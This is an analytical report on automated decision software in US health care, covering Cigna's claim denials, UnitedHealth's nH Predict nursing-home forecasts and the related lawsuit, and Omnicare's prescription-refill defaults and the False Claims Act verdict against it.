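Neither the investigation nor the court filings give the share of PxDx denials that were wrong. Cigna's 94% figure is the share of claims it paid automatically, and the 5% figure is an estimate of how many people would appeal. In May 2023 ProPublica reported that the chair of a congressional committee had asked Cigna for documents and noted that members of its Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five prior authorization denials and won about 80% of those appeals. Those figures come from a different process, and the success rate of appeals doesn't measure how many of all denials were wrong, because patients choose which ones to contest.

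To measure the error rate, independent doctors would have to check a random sample of PxDx denials against the patients' medical records. They would need to count two kinds of mistake separately. In one, the patient has an accepted diagnosis but the claim carries the wrong code, and the provider can fix the problem by resubmitting the claim with the right code. In the other, Cigna's list omits a condition that justifies the test, so an honest resubmission will fail too. The average loss from a wrongful denial is also uncertain, because we don't know how many providers resubmitted denied claims and how many patients paid the bill themselves.

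Each percentage point of error would mean 3,000 wrongful denials in the two months that ProPublica examined. At the appeal rate Cigna expected, patients would have appealed about 150 of them.

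## UnitedHealth's length-of-stay predictions for nursing home patients

A day in a nursing home costs about as much as the vitamin D test that Cigna refused to pay for, so an insurer that stops paying one day too early makes an error of less than $400. But an insurer that stops paying usually stops for the rest of the stay, and a patient who can't afford the bill goes home, perhaps before she can climb the stairs there.

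UnitedHealthcare leaves these decisions in its Medicare Advantage plans to naviHealth, a company that its parent, UnitedHealth Group, bought in 2020 for $2.5 billion. naviHealth's program, nH Predict, forecasts how long a patient will stay in a nursing home. Patients who are suing say that the forecast determines when coverage ends. UnitedHealth says that doctors decide, and no court has yet ruled on the dispute.

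### From the forecast to the notice

After a hospital stay, a patient who still needs daily nursing or therapy may move to a skilled nursing facility, the kind of nursing home that Medicare covers. Traditional Medicare pays for up to 100 days. A Medicare Advantage plan must offer the same benefit, but it can check during the stay whether the patient still qualifies.

According to the patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. The complaint takes this description from Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT. The same paragraph of the complaint accuses UnitedHealth of using nH Predict's forecasts to cut off payment, and UnitedHealth denied the paragraph.

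UnitedHealth's lawyers listed the program's outputs in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). These outputs include an estimated length of stay, the likely improvement in the patient's abilities, the intensity of therapy, the help needed at home, the risk of a return to hospital, and where similar patients went next. The plaintiffs call the program an AI model, and UnitedHealth calls it a "data-driven care support tool". Either term could describe a table of averages or something far more complex.

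UnitedHealth describes the steps that follow for a patient already in a nursing home:

1. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, works with the patient and the facility.
2. The coordinator sets a date for checking whether the patient still needs to be there. nH Predict helps with the choice of date, but the coordinator has the last word.
3. For that check, the coordinator collects records from the facility and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. Coordinators may approve care but not deny it.
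4. The medical director, who is a physician, reviews the patient's clinical information against Medicare's criteria and decides.

If the decision is no, the patient receives a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage. Where the complaint gives exact dates, coverage ended two to five days after the notice. The patient can appeal to an outside reviewer under contract to Medicare.

On this account, the software produces the forecast and people do everything else. The forecast affects when someone asks whether the patient should leave, but not what they decide. The plaintiffs say that naviHealth forces its nurses and doctors to follow the forecast. The two sides had not agreed on any facts when they summarised their cases in a joint filing, the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025).

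Even if UnitedHealth's account is accurate, the timing of reviews can greatly affect a patient's risk of wrongly losing coverage. Suppose each review of a patient who still needs care has an independent 10% chance of wrongly ending coverage. Over four reviews, the risk rises to 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). If the first review falls near the forecast date, the patients who recover most slowly will go through the most reviews. Jackie Martin, one of the patients in the lawsuit, allegedly received three notices in 15 days. He won his appeals against the first two and did not contest the third.

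About 1,500 coordinators handle continued stays, and 122 medical directors decide the cases that coordinators refer. UnitedHealth says new directors train for eight to twelve weeks. The time a director spends on each case is unknown, because there is no equivalent of the spreadsheet that showed how fast Cigna's doctors worked.

### Right for the group, wrong for the patient

A forecast based on similar patients can be accurate on average and still be far off for an individual, especially when a few people stay much longer than the rest. For example, ten hypothetical patients who look alike on admission might need 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 18 and 60 days, an average of 17.

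Forecasting 17 days for each patient gives the exact total for the group, which is useful to an insurer setting a budget. But no patient needs exactly 17 days, eight are ready to leave earlier, and the forecast is off by an average of 8.8 days. The patient who needs 60 days may have caught an infection in her second week, which no program could have predicted from her admission form.

If the insurer stops paying on day 17, it covers 126 days instead of 170. Of the 44 days it avoids, one belongs to the patient who needed 18 days and the other 43 to the patient who needed 60, whose bill at $380 a day is $16,340. An auditor who looked only at how many patients left on time would find that the cut-off was harmless for eight out of ten and cost a ninth patient $380.

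Forecasting the median, or middle value, would not solve the problem. The median here is 12.5 days, and ending coverage then would be too early for five patients instead of two. Forecasting a range would reflect the uncertainty better, but would not give a single date on which to stop paying.

### A forecast used as a staff target

In November 2023, Ross and Herman reported in STAT that UnitedHealth's managers had set a target of keeping nursing home stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected. ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials* (2023) described the target as a requirement for workers. The plaintiffs make the same claim in their complaint and add that employees who departed from the forecast faced discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth has denied those allegations in court.

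Forecasts are normally judged by their accuracy, but under such a target managers use the forecast to judge the stays and the people who supervise them. If staff meet the target, the forecast will look extremely accurate whatever its original quality. If the shortened stays then enter the database, the next forecasts will be shorter too. No public information shows whether naviHealth feeds its results back in this way.

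One percent of a 17-day stay is about four hours. No method could predict an individual's recovery that closely, so the target only makes sense as an average over many patients. Even an average can easily miss it by chance. In the invented group, replacing the 8-day patient with a second 60-day patient would raise the average to 22.2 days, 31% above the forecast, although nobody had made a mistake. The stays in that group have a standard deviation of 14.6 days. With that much variation, a coordinator would need around 7,400 patients before chance typically moved the average by only 1%. A coordinator with fewer patients who consistently met the target would probably be doing so by adjusting the stays.

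Coordinators can't deny coverage, but they choose which cases to refer to a medical director. A coordinator whose patients are staying longer than forecast has a reason to refer a doubtful case instead of approving more days. This can increase wrongful denials even if the medical director doesn't know about the target. If directors wrongly deny 5% of the valid cases they see, increasing referrals of valid cases from 20 to 100 increases wrongful denials from one to five.

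### What the Senate investigators found

In October 2024 the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, handled requests for post-acute care. Post-acute care follows a hospital stay and is provided in nursing homes, rehabilitation hospitals and elsewhere. The staff used the insurers' data and internal documents.

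UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of prior authorization requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat patients with complex needs, rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022. CVS's denial rate stayed fairly stable, but the number of post-acute requests it put through prior authorization grew by 57.5% from 2019 to 2022. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS denied post-acute requests about three times as often as requests in general, and Humana more than 16 times as often.

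According to the internal documents, UnitedHealthcare found that one automated authorization model shortened the time spent on each case and raised the denial rate. The company attributed the extra denials to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. In late 2022, one of its working groups explored whether machine learning could predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals they would win. CVS expected to save $77.3 million over three years through a project that used artificial intelligence to reduce spending on nursing homes.

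UnitedHealthcare's explanation for the extra denials could be correct, since a program that searches a whole medical record may well find things that a hurried nurse overlooks. Handling time, denials and savings don't show whether it is, so someone would have to check a sample of the new denials against the patients' needs. An insurer could use a prediction of which denials patients will contest to find and correct its likely mistakes, or to find the mistakes that would cost it nothing because patients are unlikely to contest them.

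These figures are also weaker evidence about nH Predict than they may seem. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, who handles disputes over evidence in the lawsuit, cited the Senate report. She wrote that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate had more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That timing doesn't show that the tools caused the increase, because other things may have changed in the same years. The yearly rates also concern approval before admission, whereas the dispute over nH Predict is mainly about ending stays that have already begun.

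### UnitedHealth's defence

UnitedHealth says nH Predict is a guide for planning. A coordinator who knows roughly when someone will leave can arrange home care and order safety equipment in time, and the family has more time to find someone who can stay with the patient. The company told The Minnesota Star Tribune that medical directors, not artificial intelligence, make the coverage decisions (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025).

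The company adds that its doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient, as a Medicare rule on algorithms now requires. To qualify, a patient must need daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that, as a practical matter, she can get only as an inpatient in a skilled nursing facility. Someone who could have therapy at home does not qualify, even if she is frail and her doctor would prefer her to stay. These narrow criteria are UnitedHealth's best argument, because they explain how an insurer and a patient's therapist could disagree without any software being involved. Nursing homes may also keep people longer than necessary, and UnitedHealth's lawyers point out that Congress wanted private plans to control such costs.

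UnitedHealth also says that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals. According to the company, naviHealth's coordinators stopped using the program in prior authorization in May 2023, and its medical directors never relied on the program to deny care at that stage.

One could test whether the forecast affects the doctors' decisions by comparing patients whose medical records looked equally good on their fourteenth day, to see whether those with shorter forecasts lost coverage sooner. The forecast should make no difference after the coordinator refers a case if medical directors decide purely on the criteria. If it does, the doctors' approval would be a much weaker safeguard for patients.

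naviHealth works for other insurers too. Patients insured by Humana also blame nH Predict for denied care in their *Plaintiffs’ First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023). In the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order*, the judge dismissed part of that case and let the rest continue.

### The harm alleged for eight patients

The complaint against UnitedHealth tells the stories of eight patients. The table gives the plaintiffs' version, which they have not yet had to prove.

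| Patient | Coverage decision | Harm alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Gene Lokken, 91 | Nursing home coverage ended in July 2022, after less than three weeks of therapy for a broken leg and ankle | Family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until his death a year later |
| Glennette Kell | Coverage ended after about two weeks, with her leg immobilised by pins | About $10,000 in bills |
| Darlene Buckner | Nursing home admission refused after heart surgery and approved on appeal a day later; further hospital days refused in December 2023 | Delayed care, complications and a balance of about $67,000 |
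| Carol Clemens | Coverage ended after about two weeks, while she could say only a few words | A fall and a brain bleed within a week of going home; more than $16,768 in bills |
| Frank Perry | Repeated denials in 2023 and 2024 | Repeated falls and hospital stays; a $26,000 bill |
| Jackie Martin | Three notices in May 2023 | Died days after going home |
| Carolyn Williams | Repeated denials in spring 2023 | A fall at home and at least $5,565 in costs |
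| William Hull | Nursing home admission refused in July 2023 | A major stroke four days after going home |

Lokken's family would have paid around $150,000 over the year, far more than the price of a single day. An average cost per denied day leaves out rare, severe outcomes such as a brain bleed at home. Some of the cost falls on people who never had a policy with UnitedHealth. Williams's family hired caregivers at about $300 a day, and Perry's wife says that a company agent suggested she divorce him so that he could qualify for public assistance.

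UnitedHealth responds to these stories in a proposed answer filed with *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026). The company admits that it covered Lokken's care from 1 to 20 July 2022 and didn't cover what followed. It denies that it failed to review his records, and says it doesn't know enough to confirm what his family paid. It also says that Kell's plan had no premium, whereas the complaint says she paid $130 a month. The complaint puts Martin's death at three days after he went home in one paragraph and four days in another.

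Before holding that the software harmed these people, a judge or jury would have to find that they still qualified for coverage, that a forecast led to the denials, and that longer care would have prevented the injuries and deaths. No court has made any of these findings. The patients were old and seriously ill, and some might have had a stroke or died even if they had stayed in a nursing home. The plaintiffs answer that staff there would probably have recognised Hull's symptoms and got him treated sooner. That is plausible but hard to establish for one patient. Comparing many similar patients, some of whom kept their coverage for longer, would give better evidence of how often early discharge causes serious harm.

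If UnitedHealth has accurately described the limits on its use of nH Predict, the program could not have produced some of these denials. The refusals to admit Hull and Buckner to a nursing home came after May 2023. Buckner's later denial concerned a hospital, and three of Perry's concerned inpatient rehabilitation. Three of the plaintiffs suing Cigna lost their claims about its software because of a similar gap between their denials and the software's use.

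### The figures on appeals

The plaintiffs open their complaint by alleging a 90% error rate, now the best-known number in the case. Potter (2026) pointed out in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* that people were still sharing it as breaking news in September 2026. Later in the complaint, the plaintiffs explain the rate by alleging that more than 90% of denials are reversed through internal appeals or by administrative law judges. They make this claim "upon information and belief", the usual wording for something a party believes but cannot yet prove. UnitedHealth denies it and says the figure appears to cover the whole Medicare Advantage market.

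The plaintiffs also allege that over 80% of appealed prior authorization refusals are reversed, citing a senator's statement at a 2023 hearing. They allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but that figure comes from a study of the insurance that people under 65 buy on public marketplaces, not from Medicare Advantage. Even if all these figures were right, the percentage of appealed refusals that are reversed would not be the percentage of all refusals that are wrong.

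The patients' own appeals succeeded less often than the 90% figure suggests. The complaint describes eleven first appeals for which it names the outside reviewer, and the patients won five and lost six. Lawyers chose these eight patients, so they are not a representative sample, but the losses matter because the reviewers were independent of UnitedHealth. Kell won her first appeal on 27 September 2023, but on 10 October the same reviewer decided she no longer needed skilled nursing care. Even a careful outside reviewer may be uncertain about the right day to end coverage.

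Winning an appeal doesn't necessarily end the denials, either. Kell's second denial letter arrived the day before she won her appeal against the first. The plaintiffs allege that naviHealth tells employees to issue a new denial after each successful appeal, which UnitedHealth disputes. Martin's son says he explained his father's condition to naviHealth's staff, and they told him the weekly notices would continue.

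### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

The plaintiffs filed the lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota on 14 November 2023, making seven claims and asking to represent other UnitedHealth members across the country. On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the case in the court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). He held that the Medicare Act, which overrides state laws that regulate the same matters as its own standards, barred the claims for unjust enrichment, insurance bad faith and violations of state insurance statutes. Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealthcare AI Lawsuit Can Proceed, Federal Judge Rules* (2025) counted four dismissed claims, while the parties count five.

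Two claims survived, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts. Both rest on the Evidence of Coverage, the document that sets out a member's benefits. In it, UnitedHealthcare promises that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions about care. Tunheim wrote that to resolve these claims, the court needed only to ask whether the company "complied with its own written documents" (quoted in the Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). According to DLA Piper's *Lawsuit over AI usage by Medicare Advantage plans allowed to proceed* (2025), he also excused the plaintiffs from first completing every stage of Medicare's appeals process.

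The ruling let the case proceed by narrowing it. The outcome could now depend on whether software or doctors made the decisions, regardless of whether the denials were medically sound. The promise mentions clinical staff as well as physicians, which may help UnitedHealth, since its coordinators are clinicians. It is harder to say whether a doctor has really made a decision if someone else's forecast and target determined which cases reached her. The judge in the Cigna case held that a medical director must do more than push a button, but that ruling came from a California district court and does not bind a court in Minnesota.

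UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny the named patients nursing home care. Elkins refused in September 2025. By February 2026 the company had produced about 55,000 pages, and the plaintiffs wanted more. Her order of 9 March 2026 gave them much of what they asked for:

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
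|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | Documents on its purpose, design, expected benefits and use, and the names of its developers | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
| Coverage decisions | Policies and training for nursing home claims since 2017 | The same material for rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals |
| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and on projected savings | General figures on revenue and profit |
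| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | Reviews of nH Predict by the company's AI board, and government investigations of AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |

The staff records may be the most informative, because evaluations and disciplinary files should show whether the 1% target existed, whom it covered and what happened to employees who missed it. Without the data and source code, the plaintiffs will find it harder to measure how accurate the forecasts were. But their contract claims depend on how UnitedHealth used the forecasts. Even if the forecasts were perfectly accurate, the company could have broken its promise by letting the program make a decision that was supposed to be left to people.

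The most recent dispute is over what the plaintiffs call price premium damages, which they want in addition to compensation for individual losses. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), they argue that members overpaid for their plans because they paid for a review by clinicians and did not get one. To calculate the overpayment, the plaintiffs asked for the bids that UnitedHealth has submitted to Medicare since 2017, which include forecasts of how much care members will use.

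On 10 August 2026, UnitedHealth asked permission to add a defence based on the filed rate doctrine, which prevents people from suing for the difference between a price a regulator approved and the price it might have approved if the company had behaved differently. UnitedHealth said it had learned of the plaintiffs' theory only in April. The plaintiffs replied that they had disclosed it by July 2024, and that their complaint was about a service they never received, not the approved price. Elkins allowed the new defence on 1 September, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). She did not decide whether it would succeed.

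Price premium damages are attractive to the plaintiffs because one formula could cover the whole class, whereas individual losses might require evidence about each patient's medical needs. But premiums are a poor measure of the harm alleged in the complaint. Martin paid $28 a month, so a full refund for a year would be $336. If UnitedHealth is right about Kell's plan, she paid no premium that it could refund.

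The plaintiffs had until 31 December 2026 to request class certification, but in September Elkins told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining deadlines. UnitedHealth's lawyers wrote in August that the trial was more than eighteen months away, which would put it in 2028. Hull had died by July 2026, when the plaintiffs filed *Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) so that his executors could take his place. Of the eight patients, only Kell and Buckner are still suing in their own names.

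## Omnicare's automatic prescription refills

Omnicare, a pharmacy company that supplies care homes, used software that kept refilling prescriptions after they had expired or run out. Medicare and other public programs paid for the refills, at an average of about $41 each. In April 2025, a jury found that Omnicare had submitted more than 3.3 million false claims.

Omnicare was the largest pharmacy company of its kind in the United States, with about 160 pharmacies serving more than a million people a year. CVS Health bought it in 2015 for about $12.7 billion. That June, Uri Bassan, the pharmacist in charge of Omnicare's Albuquerque pharmacy, filed a whistleblower suit under the False Claims Act. The government joined the case in 2019, and most of what the public knows about the software comes from the Justice Department's complaint. The jury found that Omnicare had submitted false claims,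 but its verdict doesn't confirm every detail in the complaint.

### The Retirement setting

When a new prescription arrived, an Omnicare technician typed in the drug, the dose, the date and the number of refills. A pharmacist then checked that the prescription was valid and that the drug suited the patient, looking for allergies, dangerous combinations and duplicate treatments. Pharmacists normally didn't repeat this check for refills. One pharmacist in Ohio said management expected up to 75 of these checks an hour, or one every 48 seconds.

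About 60% of the pharmacies used a computer system called OmniDX, which had a field labelled "Retirement" for each care home. The user guide told staff to enter Y for an assisted living or retirement home and N for anything else, such as a skilled nursing facility. The answer determined how the software treated every ordinary prescription in the building:

| | Retirement set to Y | Retirement set to N |
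|---|---|---|
| Number of refills | Staff had to enter a limit | Unless staff overrode it, the software filled in a high default, which was 99 for patients in Medicare's drug benefit, Part D |
| Refills used up | The software stopped and asked for a new prescription | The software issued a new prescription number and reset the count |
| Prescription expired | The software stopped and asked for a new prescription | The software issued a new number and changed the issue date to the date of the refill |

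At one refill a month, 99 refills would last more than eight years. Most states let a prescription run for one.

Omnicare's staff called the automatic renewal a "rollover". The prescription had a new number, but the system processed it as a routine refill, so it skipped the pharmacist's first check. If Omnicare had asked for a new prescription, a doctor would have had to decide whether the patient still needed the drug, and a pharmacist would then have checked the prescription again.

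It also made the error harder for anyone outside Omnicare to see. When the pharmacy billed an insurer, OmniDX gave the rollover date as the date the doctor wrote the prescription, so an insurer whose software checked for old prescriptions would have found a recent one. But in October 2015 an assisted living home in Pennsylvania noticed that a label showed 99 refills remaining while Omnicare's customer website showed none.

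The other pharmacies used a system called Oasis, in which a different field had much the same effect. OmniDX also had a weakness in its "cycle fill" program, which refilled all the regular drugs for many residents of a home on the same day. For most of the period, cycle fill prescriptions rolled over even if the Retirement field was correctly set to Y. Staff at the home were supposed to sign a form approving each shipment, but when Omnicare's auditors checked ten homes served by one Californian pharmacy in 2013, they found no signed forms. The pharmacy relied on the homes to refuse or return drugs they didn't want.

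The government identified 3,242 homes, of which 1,256 had the wrong setting in OmniDX, 510 had the wrong setting in Oasis and 1,476 were affected by cycle fill. According to the complaint, hurried and poorly trained staff also caused invalid refills by accepting unsigned forms, old hospital medication lists and faxed requests as prescriptions. The software could then refill those orders indefinitely. The jury's total does not show how many false claims came from each cause.

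### Nursing homes and assisted living

OmniDX had two modes because the law treats two kinds of care home differently. A skilled nursing facility provides nursing around the clock, and a doctor supervises each patient's care. Doctors there write chart orders, which they regularly review and sign and which often have no refill limit. Some states let a pharmacy keep supplying a drug on a chart order until the doctor ends it, so continuous refills could be lawful there. Many other states make chart orders expire, often after a year, so the N setting could be wrong even for a nursing home.

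Assisted living residents typically have their own apartments and get help with washing, dressing and taking their medicines. They see their own doctors elsewhere. The four largest assisted living companies told the government that none of the homes it had asked about had doctors on staff to monitor residents' drugs. State laws generally require these residents' prescriptions to specify a quantity or a number of refills, and to expire, usually after a year. The expiry date gives the doctor a regular chance to reconsider the drug. Omnicare's own manual said that ordinary prescriptions needed a new order after 12 months.

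The complaint describes a Maryland man whose doctor prescribed amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, in February 2015 and authorized two refills. Omnicare allegedly kept sending it every month until at least December 2016, about 20 months after the refills should have run out. He may well have needed it all that time, since people often take blood pressure drugs for years, but Omnicare had no prescription covering those extra months.

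### Default settings and mass error

A default is the value that software uses when nobody enters one. It saves time when the missing value is nearly always the same, but it also means that leaving a value out has the same effect as choosing the default. At Omnicare, when the number of refills was missing, someone should have asked the doctor. Instead, if the Retirement field was set to N, the software set the number to 99.

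A wrong Retirement setting affected every ordinary drug taken by every resident of a home until someone changed it, whereas a mistyped refill count affects one drug for one patient. If all the false claims in the verdict came from the 3,242 homes the government identified, they would average about 1,030 per home. Local employees generally chose the setting without a standard procedure, and most of the pharmacists who dispensed the drugs did not know it existed.

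Defaults that let a transaction through also tend to survive because their errors cause few complaints. If a resident's expired prescription is refilled anyway, she gets her tablets, the home has no missed supply to deal with, and the pharmacy gets paid, whereas blocking the refill leads to phone calls the same day. In July 2012 an Omnicare computer specialist told compliance staff that one OmniDX setting would stop assisted living prescriptions from rolling over, but that a North Carolina pharmacy had chosen not to use it because "they didn't want to block ALF [assisted living facility] orders". When Omnicare tried a similar change in Sacramento in December 2014, the pharmacy there had thousands of orders it could not fill. A manager wrote that the pharmacy had probably been filling them without the right number of refills, and suggested reversing the change for the time being.

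Her suggestion was partly reasonable, because some of those orders may have been for heart or epilepsy drugs that patients could not safely stop taking. Stopping them suddenly could have done more harm than another month of refills. But a pharmacy could reduce that risk by asking the doctor a few weeks before the prescription runs out, and state rules usually let pharmacies dispense without a valid prescription in an emergency.

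Asking for renewals in time looks like a small burden for pharmacies that filled thousands of orders a day. If each renewal had covered 12 monthly refills, Omnicare would have needed about 278,000 renewals to avoid the 3.34 million false claims. Over eight years and 160 pharmacies, that is around 220 a year for each pharmacy, or less than one per working day. The real number would have been higher in states with shorter limits, and some pharmacies served far more assisted living residents than others.

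The pharmacy had a financial incentive not to check refills with doctors. Suppose an auditor examines one refill in 100 and takes back the price of every invalid one it finds. A wrong $41 refill would then cost the pharmacy an average of 41 cents, less than the staff time for a call to a doctor's office. As with Cigna's denials, the company that controlled the software would bear only a small part of the cost of a wrong decision, unless someone treated the errors as fraud.

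### Warnings and a delayed fix

In August 2012, Omnicare's own auditors wrote in a draft report on a South Carolina pharmacy that staff did not consistently obtain renewals because no automatic process stopped the pharmacy from dispensing after 12 months. They called this a common issue in that year's audits. The draft went to several compliance managers, including the chief compliance officer, who, according to the government, did nothing about it. That year, Omnicare paid $50 million to settle claims that it had dispensed controlled drugs to care home residents without valid prescriptions. It improved its checks on controlled drugs but allegedly did little about other drugs.

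In a 2014 agreement with Utah's regulator, the Salt Lake City pharmacy promised a computer update that would automatically stop old prescriptions after a year, but it didn't change the Retirement settings until late 2016. In the meantime, an assisted living home learned that the pharmacy was sending about 200 drugs a month on expired prescriptions. A technician suggested searching OmniDX for other cases, but the managers refused. The search could have shown the full extent of the problem at that pharmacy, but neither the home nor its residents could run it.

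In April 2015, while Omnicare's regional compliance officers were listing computer projects for the chief compliance officer, one of them wrote that in more and more states the systems were letting year-old prescriptions roll over to a new number without any paperwork or action by a pharmacist. The head of the group that dealt with outside audits replied that the company had programmed a possible fix the year before, "but no one is rolling it out now." Six months later, a senior manager wrote, "I imagine the scope of this is huge," after learning that a whole assisted living home in Maryland had the wrong setting.

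Insurers' audits also found many invalid refills, but the sums were small. At Bassan's pharmacy in Albuquerque, auditors found fault with 54 of 99 refills and calculated an overpayment of $13,080.91. Audits found no valid signed order for 43% of sampled claims in Atlanta and 52% in Nacogdoches, Texas. A missing document doesn't prove that the doctor never wrote one, and auditors may have chosen suspicious claims, so these percentages aren't error rates for the whole company. The percentages were high enough to justify a wider check, but a company of Omnicare's size could easily absorb a repayment of $13,000.

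Omnicare began fixing the problem in late 2015. It changed the Retirement field to Y for hundreds of homes, stopped cycle fill rollovers for retirement homes in May 2016, and made Y the automatic setting for homes without skilled care in December 2016. It did not address the Oasis system until early 2018. The government says the companies acted only after they learned of its investigation.

These details are allegations, but the trial judge reached a similar conclusion about the warnings. In *Memorandum Decision on Statutory Penalties*, McMahon (2025) wrote that employees and state regulators had repeatedly warned Omnicare, and that the company had developed fairly simple solutions but declined to use them for years. She considered this very significant. A company has a much weaker defence if it knew about a software fault and had already developed a fix.

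### The verdict

The trial in New York lasted four weeks. The jury was unanimous, according to the *Statement Of U.S. Attorney Jay Clayton On The Verdict* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2025). The jury put the government's loss at $135,592,814.70. McMahon's decision gives the number of false claims as 3,341,032 in one place and 3,342,032 in others, a difference too small to affect any of the amounts below.

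| Amount | Total | Per false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Damages found by the jury | $135.6 million | $41 |
| Damages after tripling | $406.8 million | $122 |
| Penalties imposed by the judge | $542 million | $162 |
| Whole judgment | $948.8 million | $284 |
| Lowest penalties under the statute, read literally | About $26.9 billion | About $8,050 |

The unit loss of $41 is the average amount the government paid per refill when it owed nothing. The government would have saved less than $41 per refill on average if Omnicare had followed the rules, because doctors would have renewed many of the prescriptions. If they had renewed 90% of them, for example, the public programs would have saved about $14 million over the whole period. McMahon acknowledged that many and perhaps most of the drugs would have been covered if Omnicare had obtained proper prescriptions. But she said that nobody could now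 work out which ones, and that Omnicare had not followed the rules.

The case also allows a rough upper estimate of the error rate, which the Cigna and UnitedHealth cases so far have not. The government says Omnicare submitted well over 35 million claims for ordinary drugs for Medicare patients in assisted living alone. The 3.34 million false claims would be less than 10% of those, and an even smaller share if claims to the other programs were included. But the jury could count only the claims the government had proved false, so the true rate may have been higher than the verdict implies.

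Arnold & Porter's *A Lost Cause* (2025) reports that CVS argued at trial that the practice was lawful in many states and that CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, accepted it. If true, this would have been a strong defence, since a false statement leads to liability only if it could influence payment. But the government's complaint cited an Omnicare audit specialist who said that CMS's auditors rejected rollovers. The companies had earlier argued that the federal rule requiring valid prescriptions took effect only in 2013, but the court refused to dismiss the case on that ground, according to Frier Levitt's *Jury Finds Long-Term Care Provider Liable in $135.6 Million Prescription Fraud Case*.

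CVS's liability was less clear than Omnicare's, because CVS had not submitted any of the claims. Goodwin's *DOJ, Omnicare, and CVS Reach Settlement Over Decade-Long False Claims Act Dispute* (2026) explains that merely knowing about a subsidiary's false claims is generally not enough to make a parent company liable, but directing them clearly is. McMahon placed CVS between the two and called it a "close" question whether the jury should decide. She pointed out that CVS had made an agreement with the government over Omnicare's earlier conduct, and that the agreement covered dispensing systems. Arnold & Porter's *They Won't Back Down* (2025) also reports evidence that CVS's chief compliance officer knew of the prescription problems. The jury found that CVS had caused 1,016,039 of the false claims but no damages. McMahon thought the jurors almost certainly meant that CVS had added nothing to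 the loss Omnicare caused.

### Penalties for small claims

For claims before November 2015 the False Claims Act's minimum penalty was $5,500, and for later ones it was $13,946. If the claims attributed to CVS were the later ones, the minimum comes to

2,324,993 × $5,500 + 1,016,039 × $13,946 ≈ $27.0 billion,

which is close to the $26.9 billion in McMahon's decision and about 200 times the government's loss.

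As in the earlier example of $40 claims, the penalties are so large relative to the damages because each claim was small. For N false claims, each with a minimum penalty of f and a loss of u, the penalties come to N × f and the damages before tripling to N × u, so the ratio is f / u. At $41 a claim, the minimum penalty is more than 130 times the loss for the older claims and about 340 times for the newer ones. The ratio would be the same for ten refills as for three million, but the total penalty for ten refills would be too small to raise concerns about bankruptcy.

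The Excessive Fines Clause of the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution limits such penalties. Under a 1998 Supreme Court decision, a fine violates the clause if it is grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offence. Courts in New York weigh the nature of the offence, whether the law was aimed at people like the defendant, the largest penalty available and the harm done. The government avoided most of the problem by asking for $542 million, four times the jury's damages. Omnicare argued that the Constitution allowed no more than the damages themselves, $135.6 million. It relied on a Supreme Court case in which the justices suggested that such a limit might apply to punitive damages when the actual loss is already large.

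McMahon granted the government's request. She found that the earlier case concerned jury discretion, not penalties fixed by Congress, but still took from it that the size of the loss matters. Other appeals courts had upheld far higher ratios, including one of about 1,500 to 1, but the loss in that case was only $755.54. For a loss as large as the government's, she thought four to one was probably the most the Constitution would permit. She also wrote that penalties in the billions would have shocked her conscience. Nobody had asked her to impose the statutory minimum, so that remark was not a ruling on it. According to Sidley's *District Court Recognizes that Even Minimum FCA Civil Penalties Could Be Unconstitutional*, federal courts in Minnesota and Texas have gone further and held minimum penalties excessive.

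Her approach largely stops per-claim penalties from being especially severe for small, repeated errors. If the penalty can't exceed four times the loss, a company that overbills $41 on a claim faces a penalty of at most about $162, even though the statute sets a minimum of thousands of dollars. With tripled damages added, the company owes at most seven times the loss. That is still a heavy sanction, but it rises with the money lost, so it stays low when each decision causes a small financial loss, even though the effects on health may be large.

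### Patient harm

CVS described the dispute as a technical matter of record-keeping and said no one had shown that a patient was harmed. McMahon agreed that there was no evidence that a single patient had suffered, but she still called the case "a very big fraud on the Government", because it had gone on for most of a decade with Omnicare's knowledge. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a company can defraud the government without harming patients.

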